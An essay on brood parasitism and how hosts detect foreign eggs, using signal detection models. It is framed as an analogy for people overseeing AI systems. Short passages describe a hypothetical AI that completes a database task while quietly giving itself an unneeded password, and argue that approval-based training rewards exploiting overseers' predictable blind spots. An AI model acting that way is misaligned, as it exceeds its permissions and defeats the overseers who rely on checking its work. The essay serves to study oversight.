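# Can weaker principals detect exploitation by more capable agents? Evidence from brood parasitism

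## What is brood parasitism, and why compare it with overseeing AI?

In brood parasitism, one animal (the brood parasite) leaves its young for another (the host) to raise. Some fish and insects breed this way, but most of the research concerns birds. Many bird species do it occasionally, for instance when a female has no nest of her own. Obligate brood parasites breed only this way, so they build no nests and raise no young. They make up about 1% of bird species and have evolved seven separate times. *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds* (Folk, 2025) lists 108 species: 64 cuckoos, 20 African finches, 17 honeyguides, six cowbirds and one duck.

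A host has to judge whether an egg is its own from what it can see in its nest. People who supervise AI systems face a similar judgement when they have to decide whether to accept a piece of work without having seen how the system produced it. Biologists have spent decades putting odd eggs into nests and recording what the hosts do, so there is a good deal of evidence about when this kind of judgement succeeds.

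### One cuckoo in one nest

The best-known parasite is the common cuckoo of Europe and Asia. One of its regular hosts is the reed warbler, a bird smaller than a sparrow that hangs its nest between reed stems. The zoologist Nicholas Davies has studied both species for much of his career at Wicken Fen, a marsh in Cambridgeshire. His *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (1999) reports that a female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. She comes to the nest in the late afternoon, during the days when the warblers are laying their own clutch of about four. She removes one warbler egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds.

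Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* that brood parasites take 3 to 10 seconds to lay an egg, while other species take 20 to 103 minutes. They also filmed cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in north-east China and found that cuckoos may steal a host egg because biting on something helps them lay faster. Cuckoos with something to bite on laid in about 5 seconds, compared with 8 in an empty nest, and a blue stick worked as well as an egg. Speed matters because hosts attack cuckoos they catch at the nest.

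The female cuckoo carries her egg inside her for an extra day before laying, which gives it a head start, and it usually hatches before the warblers' eggs. The chick is naked and blind, but it works each remaining egg onto its back and heaves it over the rim of the nest. It does the same to any warbler chick that has hatched. Davies says this starts a few hours after hatching, but it can start later. For nests of the great reed warbler, a bigger relative, Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009), in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, cite an average of two days after hatching, with the urge typically gone by the fifth day. They left the host's clutch in place at 21 nests, and in every nest the cuckoo chick removed all of it.

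The warblers then feed the cuckoo for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight. They raise no young of their own from that nest.

### What the host loses

Not every parasite is this destructive. The harm that a parasite does to its host's breeding, which biologists call virulence, varies widely both between and within parasitic species (Kilner, 2005).

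Honeyguides, like the common cuckoo, are among the brood parasites most harmful to their hosts. Their chicks hatch with hooks on their bills. Spottiswoode and Koorevaar (2011), in *A stab in the dark*, put infrared cameras into nest holes in Zambia and filmed greater honeyguide chicks biting and shaking newly hatched host chicks in complete darkness. One to five minutes of attack was enough to kill a host chick. One image shows a host parent trying to feed a honeyguide chick that is attacking the parent's own chick.

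Roughly a third of parasitic bird species do not kill the brood, according to Gloag, Tuero and colleagues (2011), in *The economics of nestmate killing in avian brood parasites*. Cowbirds, for example, grow up beside the host's chicks, and the host often raises some of its own, though the adult cowbird may have punctured some eggs and the cowbird chick may starve its nestmates by outcompeting them. Why would a parasite tolerate rivals for food? Gloag and colleagues answer with a small model. More begging mouths make the parents bring more food, but they also divide it among more chicks. For a single parasite chick, the food it gets is

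$$F = P_{max}\,\frac{1 - e^{-m(N_h + b)}}{1 + N_h/c}$$

Here $P_{max}$ is the most food the parents can deliver, $N_h$ is the number of host chicks, and $m$ sets how strongly the parents respond to begging. The parasite's ability to stimulate the parents, relative to one host chick, is $b$, and its relative ability to grab food once it arrives is $c$. With $m = 0.5$, the value used in the paper, a parasite that begs only as effectively as a host chick ($b = 1$) gets 39% of the maximum when it is alone. With two host chicks in the nest, it gets 52% if it is four times as good as each of them at grabbing food, but only 26% if it is equally good.

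Their field experiment in Argentina supported this. Shiny cowbird chicks ate more and grew faster when they shared a nest with the chicks of the much smaller house wren, but did better alone in the nests of the much larger chalk-browed mockingbird. So how much a host loses by keeping a parasite depends partly on whether the parasite benefits from the presence of the host's own young. A house wren that keeps a cowbird's egg may lose only part of its brood, whereas a reed warbler that keeps a cuckoo's egg loses all of it.

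### Where a host can defend itself

Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, group the defences by stage of nesting. Before the parasite lays, hosts can mob or attack it, stay on the nest to block it, or nest in groups where more birds keep watch. Some weaver nests also have a long entrance tube that may keep cuckoos out. Hosts that prevent laying avoid nearly all the harm of parasitism.

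Once the parasite's egg is in the nest, the host can throw it out, bury it in the lining or abandon the clutch. The yellow warbler, a North American host of cowbirds, builds a new nest on top of the old one, and Folk mentions that the stack can get very tall. By this stage hosts have often lost an egg or two, but they can still save the rest.

Hosts have less left to save once a parasite has hatched. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia sometimes desert a cuckoo chick, but their main cue is that it is alone in the nest, and by then their own brood is dead. Gerygones, small Australasian songbirds, however, can throw out a newly hatched little bronze-cuckoo within hours, before it evicts their young. Biologists long doubted that any host rejected chicks, and many hosts that readily reject foreign eggs still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own.

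A host's last chance to detect a parasite is the fledgling stage, when young birds have left the nest but still beg for food. Feeney and colleagues knew of only one experimental case from this stage. Fledglings of the screaming cowbird look and sound like those of its host, the baywing, and they survived better in baywing care than the less similar fledglings of another cowbird species.

### Principals, agents and two kinds of error

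Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about how it did the work, which gives it room to serve itself in ways that harm the principal. These terms fit AI fairly directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, and reports that they have become more capable and more reliable. An overseer is a person, with or without the help of tools, who judges whether to accept what such a system has done.

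A host bird is a principal only in a loose sense, because it does not assign the cuckoo a task. Like an overseer, though, it bears the consequences of accepting something whose origin it did not see. Suppose someone asks an AI system to tidy a database. The system does the job well but also gives itself a password that the job did not require. The overseer sees a tidy database, much as a warbler with a cuckoo's egg in its nest sees an egg of about the right size and colour.

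Anyone trying to detect exploitation can go wrong in two ways. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) analyses hosts' decisions using signal detection theory, a general account of how to pick a signal out of noise. The theory sorts every decision into one of four outcomes.

| | The host's own egg, or honest work | A parasite's egg, or exploitative work |
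|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct acceptance. The host raises its own chick; the overseer gets useful work. | Acceptance error (a miss). The host raises a parasite; the overseer approves work that harms the people it was meant to serve. |
| Reject | Rejection error (a false alarm). The host destroys its own egg; the overseer throws away good work. | Correct rejection. The host is rid of the parasite's egg; the overseer stops the exploitation. |

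Biologists don't name hosts' errors consistently. Davies uses "recognition error" for a host that throws out its own egg, while Ruiz-Raya and Soler use it for a host that keeps the parasite's. Calling the first a "rejection error" and the second an "acceptance error" avoids the confusion.

Whenever good and bad items look alike, reducing one error increases the other. A host that tolerates only small differences from its own eggs will catch more parasites but also destroy more of its own eggs. Where it sets its acceptance threshold, the degree of difference beyond which it rejects an egg, therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does and how common parasites are.

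### The case for comparing them

The comparison rests largely on how developers train AI systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers the system gives to the same request. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the original system so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the reward model as a way to save on human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the system's reward depends on people's opinions of its answers, whether they give those opinions directly or a model imitates them.

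This kind of training reinforces whatever human judges approve of. That will mostly be good work, but where the judges make a predictable mistake, the training also rewards the system for causing it.

The argument is roughly that a receiver cannot refuse every item it is offered, because it benefits from most of them. A few items are harmful. The receiver's checks remove the harmful items that are easy to spot, and the kinds that pass become more common, because the parasites that laid them leave more offspring or because training reinforces the behaviour behind them. Over time, the receiver ends up looking for rare harmful items that its own past decisions helped to shape. If it becomes stricter, most of the additional items it rejects will be good, because good items are far more common.

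For birds the evidence behind the main steps is quite good. Exploitation is often rare: *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* reports that 10 of 195 reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen held a cuckoo's egg in 2013, and 11 of 194 in 2014. If every pair in the 2013 sample had thrown out an egg to be safe, 185 of them would have done it for nothing. (It is not rare everywhere. At one of the Chinese sites that Wang and colleagues used, cuckoos had laid in 61 of 106 nests.)

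This shaping is also visible in the cuckoo's eggs and the timing of its laying. Most European hosts that Davies and others tested reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that use those hosts lay eggs that match reasonably well. Biologists call such a resemblance mimicry when it evolved because hosts reject eggs that look different. Dunnocks don't reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that use them lay pale, spotted eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones. The cuckoo's timing also fits the host's checks. Cuckoos lay in the afternoon, and reed warblers are more likely to reject a model egg that appears at dawn than one that appears in the afternoon. They also throw out even a well-matched model egg if it appears before they have begun their own clutch.

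The cuckoo chick's eviction of its nestmates may belong here too. A mother cuckoo looks far better equipped to empty the nest than a blind hatchling. But hosts typically abandon a clutch that consists of one foreign egg, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so most of the destruction has to wait until the egg has hatched and the check that would have prevented it is over.

For AI, the corresponding steps are still predictions. Training on approval creates a similar pressure, but we can't infer from it how often exploitative work gets through or how well people spot it. A later section discusses how far the differences between a warbler and a human overseer weaken the comparison.

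Here, calling the host or overseer the "weaker" party means that it has less information and is worse at telling good items from bad ones, not that it has less strength. Wang and colleagues describe a cuckoo that died after great reed warblers chased and attacked her at their nest, and they mention ten more females found dead, mostly under great reed warbler nests. Strength does sometimes matter, since some small hosts cannot remove a parasite's egg without breaking their own. But a reed warbler can usually deal with a cuckoo's egg once it has picked the right one. Picking it is hard because the warbler was probably away when the egg arrived. An overseer who can refuse a piece of work or shut the system down may likewise have trouble telling when to do so.

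The parasite does not have to be clever either. Female cuckoo-finches, which use the nests of an African warbler called the tawny-flanked prinia, apparently do not know what their own eggs look like. Folk explains that they lay in prinia nests at random and that the prinias throw out many of the eggs, so the ones that survive are those that happened to match the prinias' own.

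## How does a host recognise a foreign egg?

A prinia that throws out a badly matched egg must be comparing it with either the other eggs in the nest or some knowledge of what its own eggs look like. The zoologist Bernhard Rensch raised the question of which in 1925, and Stephen Rothstein's *Mechanisms of Avian Egg Recognition* (1974) describes both possibilities. Under discordancy, a bird rejects any egg that differs from the majority of the clutch, and it need not know what its own eggs look like. Under what Rothstein calls true egg recognition, the bird compares each egg with its knowledge of its own eggs. Biologists now usually call this knowledge a template, which a bird may have learned or inherited.

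In most nests, both mechanisms would lead the host to the same egg, because parasites generally lay only one egg per nest and the host's eggs outnumber it. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers have to put the host's own eggs in the minority. A bird that rejects the odd egg will then throw out its own eggs and keep the foreign ones.

### When the host's own eggs are outnumbered

Rothstein studied the gray catbird, a North American songbird that lays plain blue-green eggs. The brown-headed cowbird, which parasitises it, lays whitish eggs with heavy brown and grey spots. At 17 nests, Rothstein left either no catbird eggs or just one among two or more foreign eggs. The catbirds threw out the foreign eggs every time. Rothstein also replaced the first egg of 11 clutches with a plaster model of a cowbird egg. At three of these nests, the model was gone by that afternoon, when the nest held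 no other egg to compare it with.

Oriental reed warblers can also reject a foreign egg when there are no other eggs in the nest. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put budgerigar eggs into nests in north-east China before the warblers had started laying. The birds rejected all 12 plain eggs and 10 of 12 painted with black spots. Once the warblers had several eggs of their own, the rejection rates were slightly lower, at 13 of 15 for plain eggs and 10 of 15 for spotted ones. If the birds had been comparing eggs within the clutch, the rates should have been higher at this stage.

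The same warblers kept all 30 eggs that came from other females of their species, including the 10 that appeared before laying. So they don't simply reject every egg that appears before they lay, as the reed warblers at Wicken Fen seem to do. Their template may cover the eggs of their species in general, not just those of one female. Yan and colleagues also suggest that the birds may keep an egg that closely matches their own because they are unsure whether it is foreign and would lose one of their own if they made a mistake.

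Some hosts seem to use both mechanisms. *Reject the odd egg* (Yang, Møller and colleagues, 2014) studied the ashy-throated parrotbill, an Asian cuckoo host whose unspotted eggs come in several colours. Parrotbills could pick out a foreign egg only when some of their own eggs were in the nest, which suggests they know their own eggs but need to see one to spot a foreign one. But some parrotbills threw out their own eggs when these were in the minority, as discordancy predicts.

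Rejecting the odd egg out, known as discordancy, works only when most of the eggs in the nest are the host's own. This limit rarely matters for parrotbills, since Yang and colleagues never found more than one cuckoo egg in a nest. It matters more where several parasites use the same nest. In *Multiple parasitism reduces egg rejection in the host*, Manna, Moskát and colleagues (2019) found that great reed warblers became more permissive, and made more errors, as the share of foreign eggs rose. Discordancy doesn't help the fan-tailed gerygone. As *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* explains, this bird lays about two eggs and the cuckoo usually removes one, which leaves one of each and no majority. An overseer who looks through a batch of AI outputs and queries the odd one out also needs most of the batch to be honest.

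### Nearly every warbler can reject an egg

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, followed great reed warblers in Nagano, central Japan, for three breeding seasons. (Biologists now place these birds in the same species that Yan and colleagues studied.) They recorded how the warblers treated real cuckoo eggs, most of which cuckoos had laid in the warblers' nests. They also tested clay models of cuckoo eggs, and warbler eggs painted light or dark brown.

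| Egg in the nest | Nests where the host rejected it | Rejection rate | Average days to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cuckoo egg | 48 of 78 | 61.5% | 3.7 |
| Clay model of a cuckoo egg | 26 of 35 | 74% | 2.8 |
| Warbler egg painted light brown | 55 of 70 | 79% | 2.1 |
| Warbler egg painted dark brown | 31 of 33 | 94% | 1.5 |

Nearly all the warblers could reject an egg that looked strange enough, since 94% of them threw out a dark brown one. This counts against unfinished evolution, to which biologists had often attributed intermediate rejection rates like 61.5%. In that explanation, some birds carry the genes for rejecting eggs and the rest don't yet have them. Lotem and colleagues concluded that each bird has its own threshold for how different an egg must look before it rejects it, so more birds accept a closer match. The warblers also took longer to reject closer matches.

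The real cuckoo eggs didn't match the warbler's especially well either. Nobody had seen cuckoos in the area 30 years earlier, and their eggs looked partway between the warbler's and those of a previous host, a bunting.

### Learning one's own eggs

Most of the warblers that kept a cuckoo's egg were probably young. Young females tend to breed later, and females that began laying by 6 June rejected 27 of 32 cuckoo eggs, while those that began in the next three weeks rejected only 12 of 37. Rejection rose again at the very end of the season, when most nests belong to females on their second attempt. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, had already checked for an age difference using plumage, because yearlings often keep some ragged juvenile tail feathers. Of the 19 females with such feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo's egg, compared with 9 of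 30 without them. Tail feathers are an imperfect guide to age, but errors in age would tend to hide a difference between young and old females.

The evidence suggests that the later breeders had no less reason to reject than the earlier ones. Cuckoos laid in their nests about as often (15% against 14%). When the researchers removed the cuckoo's egg from five of these mid-season nests, four produced young warblers.

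Lotem and colleagues then tested whether the younger birds lacked experience of their own eggs. In one group of nests, they replaced a single egg with a dark brown one on the fifth morning of laying, by which time the female had seen several of her own eggs. In another group, they replaced every egg soon after the female laid it, until she had four brown eggs and none of her own. If she was still sitting on brown eggs three days after the clutch was complete, they gave back one of her own eggs.

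Early breeders did well in both groups, rejecting the brown eggs at all 19 nests with a single brown egg and at 18 of 19 with a full brown clutch. Mid-season breeders rejected a single brown egg at 12 of 13 nests, but a full clutch at only 10 of 17. The birds in both groups were at the same stage of breeding, so the mid-season females' poorer result with a full clutch is hard to explain except by how much they had seen of their own eggs.

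The response to a returned egg also shows whether females compare eggs with a learned template or reject whichever egg is the odd one out (discordancy). Twelve females got one of their own eggs back alongside four brown ones. All twelve kept it, although discordancy would have led them to reject it. Three of the four early breeders then threw out every brown egg within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders did the same, and she took more than 72 hours. The early breeders, which were older, apparently remembered their eggs from a previous year and needed only a reminder.

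A further experiment let females gain experience naturally. The researchers put an egg painted light brown in some birds' first nest of the season. They let other birds incubate their own eggs first, then removed those eggs so that the females would nest again, and ran the test in the second nest. Mid-season breeders rejected the painted egg in 22 of 32 first nests, but in 20 of 22 second nests after incubating their own eggs. Early breeders showed no improvement (33 of 38 and 7 of 9), as expected if they already knew their eggs. Growing older between nests might explain the mid-season birds' improvement, but it can't explain the difference in the egg-replacement experiment.

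If young birds simply learn whatever eggs they see first, those that sat on brown eggs should have rejected their own egg when it was returned, but none did. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the females may have seen each of their own eggs briefly before the swap, or that they may be born with a preference for learning eggs of roughly the right kind.

Rothstein's catbird experiment comes closer to showing that a host can learn to recognise the wrong egg as its own, which biologists call misimprinting. At one nest, he kept removing the catbird's eggs soon after she laid them, until the nest held four plaster cowbird eggs, which the birds incubated. When he added a real catbird egg ten days after the experiment began, it disappeared within four days. It looks as if the birds rejected it because they had learned the cowbird eggs as their own, but this was a single nest, and the same birds afterwards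 kept a plaster catbird egg for at least four days.

Rothstein's wider results suggest that catbirds keep refining their knowledge of their own eggs as nesting proceeds. He gave them a bluish-white egg with 16 small brown dots, which differed only slightly from their own. All five birds that received it while still laying accepted it, and all four that received it after completing their clutch threw it out.

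A learned template has an advantage despite these risks. Rothstein points out that a female with a fixed, inherited template would reject her own eggs if a mutation changed their colour, unless another mutation changed the template to match. A female that learns can lay eggs of a new colour and still recognise them, which makes it easier for a host's eggs to evolve to look different from the parasite's.

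### Why a varied clutch calls for tolerance

A young warbler could learn what her first egg looks like and reject anything different from then on. This would protect her from most cuckoos, but only if her later eggs looked like the first. Among 202 clutches that Lotem and colleagues photographed, 19% scored above 3 on a five-point scale for variation in shade between eggs. Varied clutches were more common among females with juvenile tail feathers (10 of 24) than among other females (7 of 40).

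Suppose a female lays a dark egg one time in five, at random, and the rest are pale. The chance that she has not yet seen a dark egg is 80% after her first egg, 33% ($0.8^5$) after five and 11% after ten. If she rejects every kind of egg she hasn't seen before, she will destroy her first dark egg whenever it comes after a pale one. To avoid that, she has to accept unfamiliar eggs for a while and add them to her template, but she may also add a cuckoo's egg that arrives during this period. The 1992 paper raises the possibility that such a female goes on accepting similar cuckoo eggs for life.

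Real clutches are less random than this, because a female's successive clutches tend to look alike. What she learns from one clutch therefore still applies to the next, which makes learning worthwhile. How long she should keep learning depends on how common cuckoos are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Lotem and colleagues could not measure how often young females would make mistakes if they tried to reject eggs, because they found no way to make them try. They did find indirect evidence that such mistakes are a real risk. They showed eight people photographs of five naturally varied clutches and three clutches that each contained a painted egg the host had thrown out. The viewers ranked the clutches with painted eggs as no more varied than the natural ones. This suggests that some warblers reject an egg for a difference no greater than those found among another female's own eggs.

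Lotem and colleagues also found that, among mid-season breeders tested with a light brown egg, the females that accepted it had more uniform clutches than those that rejected it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a varied clutch made a foreign egg harder to spot. The theory could still hold if young females tolerate foreign eggs whatever their own clutch looks like, but the researchers call the result puzzling and leave it unresolved.

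The theory also predicts that long learning should matter less when the parasite's egg is easy to tell apart from the host's. Cowbird eggs usually look very different from their hosts' eggs, and when Rothstein swapped catbirds' first egg for a model, more than half of the birds got rid of it within a day. *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* (Croston and Hauber, 2015) reports that changing how much the colours varied within a clutch did not affect whether American robins, another cowbird host, rejected a foreign egg.

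### Differences that hosts ignore

Lotem and colleagues' table suggests that the more an egg differs from the host's own, the more likely the host is to reject it. But all the eggs they painted were brown. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017) tested other colour differences in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*. They put one unspotted model egg into each of 82 blackbird nests in the Czech Republic and 52 American robin nests in New York State. Some models varied from blue-green to brown, the range that birds' eggs cover in nature. Others varied from green to purple, a range not found in real eggs.

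The researchers measured colour in "just noticeable differences", where one unit is the smallest difference a bird could see under ideal conditions. Let $x$ be how much browner a foreign egg is than the host's own, with negative values for bluer eggs, and let $d$ be the host's threshold. Most earlier studies had assumed that a host responds to the size of the difference and ignores its direction:

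$$\text{reject if } |x| > d$$

Hanley and colleagues compared this with a one-sided rule:

$$\text{reject if } x > d$$

The one-sided rule fitted much better. Robins rejected an estimated 78% of eggs browner than their own and 0.4% of bluer ones. An egg 1.2 units browner than the robin's own had an even chance of being rejected, and each further unit multiplied the odds of rejection by about 11. A robin would therefore throw out a slightly browner egg but keep a much bluer one that differed far more from its own.

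The bias was weaker in blackbirds, which rejected 87% of browner eggs and 66% of bluer ones. If anything, blackbirds were less likely to reject an egg the more its overall colour differed from that of their own eggs. Neither species responded consistently to the green-to-purple range.

The rule makes sense for robins, because a cowbird's egg is about four units browner than a robin's and a robin gains little from checking for bluer ones. It is less obviously useful for blackbirds, since foreign eggs in their nests could be browner or bluer than their own. Hanley and colleagues suggest that the rule may reflect a limit on how birds process colour, or that browner eggs may more often be foreign.

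So a host can be very good at detecting one kind of difference and almost unable to detect another. Someone who tested robins only with brown eggs would conclude that they are excellent detectors, and would not learn that they accept blue eggs. Tests of human overseers carry the same risk, because a high detection rate for one kind of planted fault may not hold for another.

Features other than colour also affect rejection. In *Variation in multicomponent recognition cues alters egg rejection decisions*, Hanley, López Díaz and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on chalk-browed mockingbirds, using eggs that were either plain or spotted like the mockingbirds' own. These birds also tended to reject browner eggs, but they tolerated spotted eggs more than plain ones whatever the colour, so matching spots made them more lenient about colour. By contrast, *Which egg features predict egg rejection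 responses in American robins?* reports that robins, whose own eggs are plain, were more likely to reject a model egg if it was beige, spotted or small, all features of a cowbird's egg.

African hosts also differ in the cues they use. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, found that tawny-flanked prinias use colour and several aspects of pattern, while red-faced cisticolas respond to a particular combination of colour and contrast. In each species, the measured features explained only about a quarter of the variation in egg rejection.

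Not all hosts share the bias against brown eggs. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure-Winged Magpies* (2025) found that these magpies rejected red and blue eggs about equally often, and it lists bush warblers, green-backed tits and barn swallows among the hosts that are more tolerant of brown or reddish eggs. Hanley and colleagues had expected some variation among hosts, because if every host accepted blue eggs, cuckoos that lay blue eggs should be more common than they are.

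## When does it pay to reject a doubtful egg?

A host that notices something odd about an egg still has to decide whether to reject it. Biologists can work out when rejection should benefit the host from the parasitism rate and how much the host loses by accepting a parasite's egg or rejecting its own. They disagree about how often wild hosts destroy their own eggs by mistake, and so about whether that risk justifies keeping a doubtful egg.

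### Where to set the threshold

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve used signal detection theory to ask how animals should decide whom to accept, for example when a wasp meets another wasp at its nest. Ruiz-Raya and Soler apply his model, known as the optimal acceptance threshold, to eggs. Suppose we could measure how much each egg differs from the host's template. Most of the host's own eggs would differ a little, and a few would differ a lot. Parasite eggs would usually differ more, but a good mimic could differ less than one of the host's more unusual eggs. Because the two distributions overlap, no threshold would let the host reject every parasite egg and keep all of its own.

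To find the best threshold, take the oddest-looking egg in each nest and assume that, if a parasite has laid there, this egg is the parasite's. Let $p$ be the parasitism rate, $B$ the host's gain from removing a parasite's egg, and $C$ its loss from removing one of its own. For an egg that differs from the template by $d$, let $f_P(d)$ be how common that difference is among parasite eggs, and $f_H(d)$ how common it is among the host's own. Rejection pays when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

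$$p\,f_P(d)\,B > (1-p)\,f_H(d)\,C$$

Dividing both sides by $p\,f_H(d)\,B$ gives the rule in its usual form:

$$\frac{f_P(d)}{f_H(d)} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{B}$$

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio. For example, it is 5 if an egg's appearance is five times as common among parasite eggs as among the host's own. The right-hand side is the threshold above which the host should reject the egg.

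A reed warbler lays about four eggs, and the cuckoo takes one when she lays her own. Rejecting the cuckoo's egg can therefore save three warbler eggs, while rejecting a warbler egg by mistake loses one, so $C/B$ is about 1/3. Davies puts the average parasitism rate of British reed warblers at 6%. At that rate, rejection pays only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 5.2. At 22%, the rate on his study sites in 1985, the threshold falls to 1.2. If an egg's appearance is three times as common among cuckoo eggs as among warbler eggs, the warbler should keep the egg at the lower rate and reject it at the higher one.

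More simply, the rule is to reject an egg when the probability that it is a parasite's exceeds $C/(B+C)$, which here is one in four. A warbler that follows the rule will therefore sometimes reject an egg that is probably its own, because keeping a cuckoo does three times as much harm as losing an egg. But when only 6% of nests hold a cuckoo's egg, an egg has to look quite suspicious before the probability reaches one in four.

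The error rates depend on how closely the parasite's eggs match the host's. Suppose both distributions are bell curves of the same width, and the average parasite egg lies $\delta$ standard deviations further from the template than the average host egg. If $K$ is the likelihood ratio required for rejection, the best threshold lies $\delta/2 + \ln(K)/\delta$ standard deviations above the host's average. With $C/B = 1/3$, this threshold gives the following error rates.

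| Parasitism rate | Gap between the curves ($\delta$) | Best threshold | Own eggs rejected | Parasite eggs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 | 1.83 | 3% | 43% |
| 22% | 2 | 1.08 | 14% | 18% |
| 6% | 1 | 2.15 | 2% | 88% |
| 22% | 1 | 0.67 | 25% | 37% |

When mimicry is good and the parasitism rate is 6%, a host that keeps 88% of parasite eggs is doing as well as it can. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a host has failed to adapt. To keep fewer parasite eggs and also reject fewer of its own, a host needs eggs that are easier to tell apart from the parasite's. Some hosts have evolved such eggs.

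### What mistakes cost a reed warbler

Nobody has measured the full distributions for a wild host, so biologists usually make a simpler comparison between birds that keep every egg and birds that try to remove foreign ones. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, used it to ask how many mistakes a reed warbler can make before it would do better to keep every egg. She called the two kinds of bird accepters and rejecters, and measured their success by how many of their own eggs survive.

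Let $x$ be the clutch size. If a cuckoo has laid in an accepter's nest, the accepter raises none of its own young. Otherwise it keeps all $x$ eggs, so its average success is

$$A = (1-p)\,x$$

A rejecter with a cuckoo's egg in its nest removes it with probability $r$. That leaves $x - 1 - b$ eggs, because the cuckoo took one and the warbler breaks $b$ of its own, on average, while getting the cuckoo's egg out. If the rejecter fails to remove the cuckoo's egg, it raises nothing. In a nest without a cuckoo's egg, it mistakenly throws out one of its own with probability $e$. Its average success is therefore

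$$R = p\,r\,(x-1-b) + (1-p)\,[\,e(x-1) + (1-e)x\,]$$

The square bracket simplifies to $x - e$. When we set $A$ equal to $R$, the term $(1-p)x$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the error rate at which the two kinds of bird do equally well:

$$e = \frac{p\,r\,(x-1-b)}{1-p}$$

The values come from earlier work at Wicken Fen, where the warblers rejected 19% of cuckoo eggs ($r = 0.19$) and broke an average of 0.3 of their own eggs per rejection ($b = 0.3$). With a clutch of four, trying to reject the cuckoo egg saves an average of 0.19 × 2.7, or about half an egg, in each nest where a cuckoo has laid.

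At a parasitism rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.01 × 0.513 / 0.99, or 0.0052. A warbler that mistakenly throws out an egg in more than about one in 190 unparasitised nests would do better to keep every egg. At a parasitism rate of 10%, the break-even error rate is 0.057, or about one nest in 18. So rejection can be worthwhile for a warbler at Wicken Fen, where the parasitism rate was about 9%, but harmful for an equally skilled warbler where there are almost no cuckoos.

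Lindholm treats $r$ and $e$ as separate numbers, but in signal detection theory they are linked. To catch more than 19% of cuckoo eggs, a warbler would probably need a stricter threshold, and would then lose more of its own eggs. Her formula can show whether a given combination of $r$ and $e$ is better than keeping every egg, but not which combination is best.

In *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept* (1996), Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik estimated that a reed warbler should reject a mimetic egg only when the parasitism rate is above a break-even point somewhere between 19% and 41%.

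Davies later explained the calculation behind the lower figure. When a warbler tries to reject a mimetic egg, it removes the wrong one 30% of the time and raises the cuckoo. The other 70% of the time it removes the cuckoo's egg but also cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. On average, it is left with 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. In a nest with no cuckoo's egg, Davies assumes that a warbler that tries to reject an egg also makes mistakes 30% of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does. It therefore loses an average of 0.36 of an egg, which leaves 3.64.

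Accepters keep none of their own eggs in parasitised nests and all four in unparasitised ones. Rejecters and accepters therefore keep the same number of eggs on average when $1.75p = 0.36(1-p)$, where $p$ is the parasitism rate, which gives a rate of 17%. Davies gets 19% by rounding the number of eggs rejecters keep in unparasitised nests from 3.64 down to 3.6.

The warblers' behaviour roughly fits this estimate. They accepted 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, as they should if the risk they face is close to the British average of 6%. Their behaviour fits less well at Davies's study sites in 1985, when the parasitism rate was 22%, above the bottom of the estimated range.

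### Do hosts change their thresholds?

If hosts set their thresholds by the harm a mistake would do and the risk of parasitism, they should become stricter when they have evidence that parasites are nearby. *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs* (Hauber, Moskát and Bán, 2006) tested this by altering great reed warblers' own eggs. The birds usually accepted an egg with extra spots painted on it, as long as the natural background colour still showed. But they rejected the same kind of spotted egg if they had already thrown out an egg whose background colour was completely covered. The change happened within a single laying period, so it can't reflect genetic differences between generations.

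Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, found a similar change in the grey bushchat, a small songbird that lays blue eggs and is a common cuckoo host in Yunnan, south-west China. They used blue clay model eggs and the pure white eggs of the white-rumped munia, a finch. Among bushchats given a single foreign egg, 14 of 15 rejected a white egg but only 1 of 18 rejected a blue one. Of another 11 birds given a blue egg after throwing out a white one, 6 rejected the blue egg.

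These 11 birds had all shown that they could reject an egg, but nearly every bushchat rejected a white egg, so better detection from the start can't explain much of the difference. Timing is a more serious complication, because the birds that received the blue egg second were further into incubation and had had longer to learn what their own eggs look like. Their template may have improved while their threshold stayed the same. But they also had less to gain from rejecting the egg, because a cuckoo's egg that arrives in the middle of incubation may not hatch. Li and colleagues say that controlling for timing would require a further group of birds that accept the white egg before receiving the blue one, but too few birds accepted it.

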